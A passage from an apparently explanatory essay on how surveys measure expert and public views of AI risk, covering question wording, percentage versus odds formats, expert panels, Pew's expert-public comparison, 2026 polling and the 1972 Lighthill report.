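Another objection is that the questions prompt people to think of catastrophe. The question about long-run impact gives "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome, which might lead people to give it some probability out of politeness. The same question gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as the example of an extremely good outcome, so at least the examples are balanced. The researchers also tested their questions on people who explained their thinking aloud, much as Gallup did for its world poll.

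People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In one study, college graduates gave far lower estimates of existential risk from AI when they answered in odds than in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is reasonable if people have a definite number in mind before they see the question, but many may pick 5% because it seems suitably small.

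The organisation also acknowledges a problem with combining extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the same questions, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. A headline reporting a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates the survey's findings.

The funding has also attracted suspicion because it came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts says that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents in order to reduce bias. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so readers can check the survey themselves.

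A more fundamental objection is that AI researchers can't forecast the future of AI at all. Expertise in building AI doesn't make them experts in predicting its effects on the world. The dates they gave changed by decades depending on how the question was worded, and they disagreed so widely that most of them must be wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge much of this themselves.

In the *FAQ*, Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. The first is that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and the survey shows this to be false. The second is that policymakers have to act on some view of the future, and if they don't use the guesses of well-informed people, they will use somebody else's. The first reason is stronger because it depends only on researchers having reported their opinions honestly. The second supports consulting researchers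 among others, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. It would be sensible to treat the survey as good evidence that the danger deserves investigation, but not to rely on it for an estimate of the danger's size.

### A panel that predicts its own opinion

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, regularly surveys the same group of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. It can therefore show whether people have changed their minds, which a survey that asks new people each time can't. Many of its questions will have known answers within a few years, which makes the responses easier to check than predictions about the distant future.

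*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts in LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had the previous summer. Because LEAP follows a panel, this is better evidence that experts changed their minds than a comparison of two separate samples would be. However, these forecasts of impact don't measure how dangerous experts think AI is. In the first waves, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, an answer that someone either hopeful or fearful about AI could give.

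One of LEAP's first questions shows how easily careful researchers can misreport their own survey results. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. No official statistic will show which scenario came closest, so the institute plans to have the panel judge. It asked the experts to predict what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

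On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a critic pointed out online that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The size of the error depends on how well the panel would agree. Let *q* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is then

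*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If the panel would always recognise the truth, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so an expected share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If the panel would be divided, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, an expected share of 23% means a probability of only 7.5%. The institute didn't ask the experts how far they expected the panel to agree, so nobody could work out the probability from their answers.

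By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The critic had also complained that the question offered no scenario slower than "slow", in which AI could already do about half of all day-long freelance software jobs. A member of the research team replied that experts only had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower.

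### Asking people who work on the danger

LEAP draws on several professions, and AI Impacts invited researchers who had published papers across all areas of AI. A third approach is to ask people who specialise in the risks. In February 2026, 59 participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey and agreed to have their answers published.

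The summit's participants had studied the subject far more closely than most researchers who publish AI papers, which is a reason to listen to them. But many had presumably chosen their careers because they already thought the risk was high, so their answers can't represent AI researchers in general.

In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of the danger than people who hadn't. Grace and colleagues note that worry may have led the first group to think about the subject in the first place, so it is hard to separate knowledge of the danger from worry about it. Combining specialists in the risks and other AI researchers into a single estimate wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many of each took part, as it did in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the conference groups supplied two thirds of the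 replies.

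## Percentages or odds: asking for the chance of extinction

In a survey attached to a forecasting tournament, college graduates gave far lower estimates of existential risk in odds than in percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

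### Two answers from the same people

When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

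| Group | Response format | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates | Odds, after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Taken literally, the second estimate means the median graduate thought extinction less likely than a random baby becoming president. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimate fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

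The public's answers in a third format make it hard to believe that 1 in 15 million was their real opinion. Williams reports that the public's median prediction for the year of extinction was 2500, while the superforecasters' was 15,000. If someone means that extinction is as likely as not by 2500, and the risk is the same every year from 2022, the chance by 2100 is 1 − 0.5^(78/478), or about 11%. On the same assumption, a 1-in-15-million chance by 2100 would mean that extinction doesn't become as likely as not for about 800 million years. The year 2500 may just be a convenient round number, but it implies a risk much closer to the public's percentage answer than to their answer in odds.

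### Why the estimates fell so far

Because the same people answered both times, the gap can't come from differences between samples. It also seems far too large to come from rounding. Someone who believes 3% might well write 5%, but 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which rounds to zero. People also often round less near 0 or 100 than in the middle of the scale. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found this pattern in about half the respondents to a long-running American survey.

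A more serious problem with percentages is that people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults from a probability sample health questions. They randomly assigned some to type a percentage and others to click on a line from 0% to 100%. After rounding to whole numbers, answers of 0, 50 or 100 made up about 32% of the typed answers but only 15% of the clicked ones. The clicked answers matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as the typed ones, so the line doesn't seem to have made answers less accurate.

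Many answers of 50% may therefore not be estimates. *What can we learn from the fifties?* estimates that at least 65% of the 50% answers to one set of questions about stock market returns were uninformative. Some researchers try to prevent this by explaining the scale first. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not.

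Even so, "fifty-fifty" answers can't explain much of the graduates' result. Suppose 20 in every 100 graduates answered 50% because they had no idea. Leaving them out would move the median from about the 50th answer from the bottom to about the 40th. That might be 2% or 3% instead of 5%, which is still hundreds of thousands of times higher than the answer in odds.

Perhaps 1% feels like the smallest percentage a sensible person would give. Karger, the institute's research director, tells a related story in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and, as Karger recalls, suggested about 15%.

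Respondents rarely type decimals, at least when the question doesn't call for them. Only two of the roughly 1,800 Dutch respondents who typed their answers used a decimal when asked about the chance of a very cloudy day. The graduates, however, gave a median of 0.001% for extinction from AI by 2030, so at least half of them were willing to answer far below 1%. Their median for 2100 was 2%, which is hard to explain by a reluctance to type small numbers.

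People also generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone trying to express mild worry might therefore choose a smaller probability in odds than in percentages. Similarly, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that people sometimes gave lower estimates when they had to say how often an avalanche would occur per 100 slopes or days. Those differences were far smaller than a factor of 750,000, but the avalanche study didn't use open-ended "1 in X" odds, which let a respondent make a risk a thousand times smaller by adding three zeros.

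The examples probably affected people's answers too. Karger suspected that people who give a low percentage often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, and that known probabilities would help them. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. A guess about stings can be checked against records of deaths, but there are no comparable records for human extinction.

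Examples can also act as anchors, pulling estimates towards them even when they are irrelevant. The institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret this. These people may have badly misjudged the risk, or they may have chosen the lowest option to mean "very unlikely", in which case the number itself means little.

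The survey can't show how much of the fall in estimates came from asking for odds and how much from the examples, because the institute introduced both at once. Separating them would take four randomly assigned groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed useful variations, such as writing the lightning example as 0.0003%, or asking for odds after showing only fairly common events. If estimates stayed high when people saw only common events, the rare examples would be the more likely cause of the fall.

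### Would experts change their answers as much?

The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave only percentages. One commenter asked whether the experts' small percentages might have become something like 1 in 50,000 if the institute had asked for odds. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected them less than it affected the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed but said a much smaller shift would still matter, since reducing the experts' 3% for AI by a factor of only 1,000 would make it about 1 in 33,000.

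The superforecasters apparently didn't limit themselves to whole percentages. Their median was 0.38% for extinction from AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered diseases, so many of them must have entered small decimals. The experts' median of 3% is closer to what the graduates gave as a percentage, and so is the 5% median among the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, who also answered in percentages. But if asked for odds, the experts and researchers might not have gone as low as the graduates' 1 in 30 million. As of September 2024, the institute had not yet asked either experts or superforecasters for odds, according to Karger.

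Arguments changed the forecasts much less than the new format changed the graduates' answers. Between the start and end of the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, which may explain some of the fall in their median. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

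Researchers can at least test which format gives more accurate answers for rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described one such experiment in which, after a few hundred participants, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. Another promising method is to ask everyone to mark a line from 0% to 100%, then show those who answer below 1% an enlarged version of the bottom section. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite earlier work in which this gave finer answers that also predicted attitudes and behaviour better. Since only people who have already chosen a low answer see the enlargement, it shouldn't lower anyone else's answers.

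### Naming threats without numbers

Researchers can also ask people what they think could wipe out humanity, without asking for a probability. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) surveyed British adults through Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and kept 1,452 responses after quality checks. Respondents listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, which the researchers checked by hand. They weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

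Asked an open question about extinction threats, an estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such threats, earlier found 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands with a similar question. When YouGov let people choose up to three threats from a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI or robots.

| Threat | Named without a list, 2024 (%) | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 (%) |
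|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58 | 38 |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42 | 55 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 29 |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25 | 20 |
| AI | 9 | 17 |

The list raised AI's share of answers by more than the gap between 9% and 17% suggests. Most people who wrote their own answers gave three, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two each. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of written answers and 8% or 9% of choices from the list. Some people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people do think of it but worry about looking silly. The surveys were a year apart and used different samples, which could account for some of the difference.

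The results also depend on how answers are coded. Elsey and Moss put "war" in a separate category from nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. 42% named such weapons, but 75% named either those or war in general, so combining the categories would make war the most common answer instead of climate change. They also did not count "technology" as naming AI.

The number of choices also affects the result. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. None of these percentages is an estimate of risk, since a person can list AI as a threat but consider it extremely unlikely, or leave it out because three other threats seem worse. In another Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common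 answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the graduates' 2%, even though both surveys collected answers as percentages.

### Ranking, tracking and cost-benefit sums

Asking people to name threats or choose them from a list works reasonably well for ranking them. AI came behind climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and cosmic events in both British surveys, even though the percentages were quite different. This ranking reflects what people have in mind, which may not match what they would consider most probable after comparing the threats one by one. Median percentages work less well for ranking because so many people give the same round numbers. For example, the graduates' median for 2100 was 2% for both nuclear war and AI.

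Numerical estimates are more useful for comparisons within one format. The graduates' estimate for AI was 40% of their estimate for all causes when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds, so this ratio changed little even though the AI estimate itself was far lower in odds. Pollsters can also use either format to look for changes over time if they keep the format, examples and sampling method the same, since much of the bias should stay the same. Ranges of probability, like those offered to an audience at Harvard in 2026, can also show changes over time, though they miss any change within a range.

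Open questions can track whether more people think of AI, but the results need careful interpretation because respondents can name only three threats. Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to mention AI most. They suspect this may be because those voters were much less likely to mention climate change, which left room for another threat. Similarly, mentions of AI could rise when people worry less about pandemics, even if nobody has become more worried about AI.

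None of these formats can supply the probability for a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive and a 2% risk, it would save 16 million lives on average, at $625 each. With a risk of 1 in 30 million, it would save about 27 lives on average, at roughly $375 million each. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the programme would easily justify its cost if the risk were 2%, but not if it were 1 in 30 million.

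The calculation also needs an estimate that none of these surveys asked for, namely how much the money would reduce the risk. Elga et al. (2025) studied how people divide a budget among several possible disasters. If *s*ᵢ is the chance of avoiding disaster *i* with no spending, *a*ᵢ the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and *v*ᵢ the share of the budget spent on it, the aim is to maximise the product of

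*s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

over all the disasters. The best division depends on the ratio *s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ. For unlikely disasters *s*ᵢ is close to 1, so nearly everything depends on *a*ᵢ, the difference that money can make. But spending can't remove more risk than there is, so *a*ᵢ could be as high as 0.02 on the graduates' first answer and no higher than 0.000000033 on their second.

Averaging the two answers doesn't solve the problem. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%, because the second number is too small to affect it noticeably. The geometric mean, which gives both answers equal weight on a scale of ratios, is about 1 in 39,000. The first average is nearly 400 times the second, and the survey gives no basis for choosing between them.

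## Comparing the public with AI experts

Surveys of AI researchers and surveys of the public usually ask different questions, so a gap between their results may come from the wording. In 2024, Pew Research Center avoided this problem by asking American adults and AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports that the experts were far more hopeful about AI's effects, though the two groups had similar views on regulation.

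### How Pew chose the two samples

Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel between 12 and 18 August 2024 and weighted their answers to match the adult population. The results therefore represent all American adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

There is no ready-made list of AI experts, so Pew compiled one from the speakers and authors at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found email addresses for 7,933 people who seemed to live in the United States and invited them all. Between August and October, 1,013 took part, after confirming that they lived in the country and worked on or researched something related to AI. By this definition, an expert could be a machine learning researcher, a speaker at the AI in Finance Summit or someone who studies the ethics of algorithms. AI Impacts surveyed a narrower group of people who had all published at leading research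 venues.

About 13% of the experts Pew Research Center invited took part in its survey. The response rate for the public survey was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. But Pew can compare the public sample with a known population and weight the answers to correct for differences. Nobody knows what share of AI experts are women or work in industry, so Pew did not weight the experts' answers. Brian Kennedy explains in Pew's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that those answers represent only the experts who responded.

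The mix of experts in a sample can change the results considerably. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A sample with 70% academics and 30% company staff would give 54%, while swapping those shares would give 45%. Without knowing the true mix, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the view of the whole field.

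Pew also gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the experts, but that figure assumes the experts who answered were a random sample, and they weren't. Few replied to the first invitations, so Pew offered $25 and rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. This may have attracted people with strong feelings about AI. Members of the public panel, by contrast, had agreed to take surveys on many subjects.

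### The gaps and the agreement

| Answer in 2024 | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will harm me personally | 15 | 43 |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
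| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| I want more control over AI in my life | 57 | 55 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 53 | 62 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

The predictions about the country and about jobs covered the next 20 years. News reports often quote the 50-point gap between experts and the public on jobs, which is about how people will do their work. The gap was half as large on whether there will be fewer jobs. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

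Experts and the public could both be right about whether AI will benefit them personally, so the gap between their answers may not be a disagreement. AI experts work in a growing field and may well gain from it, while a cashier may not. A third of the public wasn't sure, but that doesn't explain the gap, which is nearly as wide without the unsure respondents. Among the rest, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit.

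In Pew's results, experts and the public shared several concerns about AI. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Both groups were also highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public), and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) therefore overstates the disagreement when it sums up Pew's results by saying that the two groups "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", apart from its effect on elections and personal relationships.

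### American opinion in 2026

Pew, Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania have all surveyed the public since then. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and 3,488 in June. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes its survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. Annenberg surveyed 1,320 in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the first survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on the yearly survey Gallup runs with Bentley University.

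| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Previous survey (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited | 50 (2025) | 52 |
| Pew Research Center, June | Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64 (2024) | 71 |
| Pew Research Center, February | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 62 (2024) | 67 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31 (2025) | 39 |
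| Gallup | Fewer jobs over the next 10 years | 73 (2025) | 79 |
| Gallup | Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 31 (2025) | 27 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative effect on the United States over 10 years | 42 (February–March) | 39 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 (February–March) | 68 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose new data centres in my area | 49 (February–March) | 61 |

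More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew and Gallup both found this using different wording and time horizons, so it is the most trustworthy trend in the table.

It is much less clear that Americans have become more negative about AI in general. Gallup found an 8-point rise in the share who think AI does more harm than good, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%. Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved since 2023, with results of 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. Its big increase came earlier, from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in the summer of 2023. Annenberg found no clear change in 2026, but its two surveys were only four months apart, too close together to detect a slow trend.

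Pew's overall figure was flat, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows large changes by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's headline mentions only the young adults. Gallup also found that young adults had become more negative. In its survey, 47% of those under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

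The age group that looks most negative depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But in Annenberg's first survey, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Many older people seem to feel uneasy about AI without expecting it to harm the country.

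The fall in confidence in government regulation of AI appears only in Pew's series, and it is strongly related to party. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Some people were probably judging the president more than the government's ability to regulate AI.

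The sharpest change was in opposition to data centres, which rose by 12 points in four months in Annenberg's survey. Because Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, a change in the sample can't explain the rise. But neither Pew nor Gallup reported a matching trend. Someone can also oppose a nearby data centre because of noise or electricity prices while remaining hopeful about AI.

Two other comparisons with 2024 are misleading because Pew changed its questions. In 2024, 43% of adults expected AI to harm them personally, while in February 2026, 31% expected it to have a negative effect on them. People probably didn't become less worried, because the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) questionnaire added the answer "equally positive and negative", which about three in ten people chose. Pew also asked about AI's effect on the United States in 2024 but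 on "society" in 2026. The share expecting a positive effect was 17% in 2024 and 16% in 2026, which suggests that the public was no more optimistic but doesn't establish a one-point fall.

Annenberg's results for different areas may be the most useful to research funders. In its first survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, and 16% a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. People who are pessimistic about AI may therefore still welcome a medical research programme that uses it, although Annenberg didn't ask who should pay.

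In a Pew survey in February, about two thirds of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were far more divided about the pace, but they answered a different question.

Pew surveyed the experts in 2024, and many may have changed their minds since, as members of the LEAP expert panel did about AI's future impact. Comparing the experts' 2024 figures with the public's 2026 figures therefore doesn't reliably measure the current gap.

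### Possible reasons for the gap

Experts differ from the public in more than their knowledge of AI. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Gender therefore explains a little of the gap, but even female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

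In 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults from an online panel and 425 people who had just finished an AI course in an online master's programme (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). Nearly all of the students had worked in computing or another technical field, but only 12% worked directly in AI, so "technology workers" describes them better than "AI experts".

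On a five-point scale, the technology workers supported the use of AI by 1.17 points more than the public did. They also expected more benefit from it, by 1.04 points for themselves and 0.82 points for society. But the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Pew later found a similar result on regulation, but this survey was done before ChatGPT and used a different kind of sample.

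O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then tested which characteristics predicted attitudes among the general public. Men, younger people and those with more education or income saw more benefit in AI, and the technology workers were more likely to have all of these characteristics. Values also predicted attitudes. Adding individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology to the statistical model roughly doubled the share of variation in expected personal benefit that it explained, from 13% to 27%.

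Only two of the four differences in values between the technology workers and the public could help explain why experts like AI. The technology workers were less individualistic and less averse to risk, but members of the public with those traits tended to support AI less. The other two differences do fit, since the technology workers were more egalitarian and less sceptical about technology. But the measure of scepticism included statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". People who agree with this would be expected to feel uncomfortable about AI too, so their agreement doesn't explain why they feel that way.

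A financial stake could also make experts optimistic. Pew found that company staff trusted AI companies more than academics did, which is consistent with this, but people who distrust those companies may avoid working for them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence. Technology workers saw much more benefit to society in self-driving cars than the public did, but slightly less in systems that recommend news and products. If their views simply followed the industry's interests, they should have favored recommendation systems too, because technology companies make a lot of money from them.

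Experts and the public may also understand "AI" differently. In Pew's research, 79% of experts said Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults thought they did so themselves. Some of the others had probably used AI without recognising it. By February 2026, nearly four in ten adults reported interacting with AI that often, and chatbots were the most common first association with the term.

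In Pew's results, the gap between experts and the public often doesn't shrink when people are asked about a particular use of AI, though it should if different ideas of AI caused most of the gap. For medical care, 84% of the experts expected a positive effect, compared with 44% of the public. This 40-point gap is about as wide as the one on AI's overall effect on the country.

### Would people agree with experts if they knew more?

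People who work with a technology every day know things about it that others don't, so it is reasonable to expect the public to move toward experts' views as it learns more. Some evidence supports this. In Annenberg's second survey, among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% were positive about its effect on the country and 29% were negative. Among those who hadn't used it at all, 9% were positive and 54% were negative.

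But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the difference doesn't show that using AI made them optimistic. Even frequent users were much less positive than Pew's experts, though Annenberg asked about the next 10 years and Pew about the next 20. Chatbot use is also a poor proxy for expertise. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 61% of experts who had used chatbots found them extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users in the general public.

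Changes over time do not fit well with the idea that people become less concerned about AI as they grow more familiar with it. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026, and chatbot use rose from a third of adults in 2024 to about half. Gallup found that 70% said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew's measure of concern stayed about the same and expectations of job loss rose. Young adults fit the idea especially poorly. In Annenberg's first survey, 89% of those under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, more than in any other age group, and they were also the most pessimistic about its effect on the country.

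This evidence isn't conclusive, because hearing about AI is different from understanding it. Much of what people heard may have been about lost jobs, and without that news they might have become more positive. Still, these surveys are not evidence that familiarity is bringing the public closer to the experts.

Experts also disagree with one another, despite their knowledge. In Pew's survey, male and female experts differed by 27 points, more than two thirds of the difference between experts and the public. Whether AI's effects will be good for the country depends partly on economics and partly on how someone weighs cheaper goods against lost jobs, so expertise in AI doesn't settle the question.

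Learning what experts know could even make people more worried. According to the AI Index, experts in LEAP consistently expected faster progress than the public did, across 68 forecasts. When the two groups' forecasts about AI's abilities diverged, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Many Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and hearing that experts expect it to move even faster might not reassure them. Similarly, in Pew's survey, a member of the public who adopted the experts' view of truck drivers would expect more job losses.

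Even if the public and experts agreed about the future, they might still disagree about policy. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about whether AI would ever be able to perceive and feel. Their forecasts were similar, with a median chance of 70% by 2100 among the researchers and 60% among the public. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers, and 41% of the public thought developers should never build them, compared with 17% of the researchers.

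In Pew's surveys, by contrast, the two groups made very different predictions but held similar views on regulation. People's forecasts about AI are evidently less closely linked to their views on how to govern it than campaigners on either side tend to assume. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found something similar among the public. People who expected to benefit from AI were much more supportive of using it, but expecting a benefit made far less difference to their support for regulation.

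The survey on subjective experience also asked each group to guess the median forecasts, and both tended to guess earlier dates than the real medians. But when asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, each group correctly estimated its own timeline. So neither group is a reliable source on what the other expects.

Deliberative polls come close to directly testing whether knowledge would narrow the gap between the public and experts, but only if the organisers include experts who disagree with each other. If they invited only optimistic engineers, a rise in participants' optimism would show that the engineers were persuasive, but it would be weak evidence of what a well-informed public would think.

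## The Lighthill report and the televised debate on British AI research, 1972-73

The experts in Pew's survey answered a questionnaire without having to defend their answers to one another. In 1972 and 1973, the Science Research Council, then the main funder of British university research, could follow experts' arguments about AI, first in print and then on television. According to the usual account, the dispute led to a collapse in British funding for the field.

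### An outsider's review

The council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research from engineers, mathematicians and biologists. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for a general review from James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, who was famous for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. Lighthill finished in July 1972. The council invited other scientists to respond, and early in 1973 it published his review with four replies as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

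Lighthill described the review as a "highly personal view" that he had reached after two months of reading and talking to researchers. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. Agar also shows that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, so the review was less independent than it appeared.

The council had at least two reasons to be impatient with the field. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers and that the council seems to have worried about the cost. There was also a long quarrel at Edinburgh. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that senior staff disagreed about the aims of AI research, and that the council called in Lighthill when it learned how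 badly they were getting on. Howe led one of the Edinburgh groups at the time, so he knew the quarrel at first hand, but not necessarily what the council was thinking.

### Three categories

Lighthill divided AI research by its purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people at particular tasks | Reading printed text, translating, working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |
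| B: building robots | Mimic human abilities without doing useful work, as a bridge between A and C | Robots that stack blocks, chess programs | Very disappointing |
| C: computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |

Lighthill had no objection to automation or to brain research, but he thought automation had more in common with engineering, and brain research with biology, than they had with each other. AI was therefore a single field only if category B, the work between them, connected the two, and he argued that it failed to do so.

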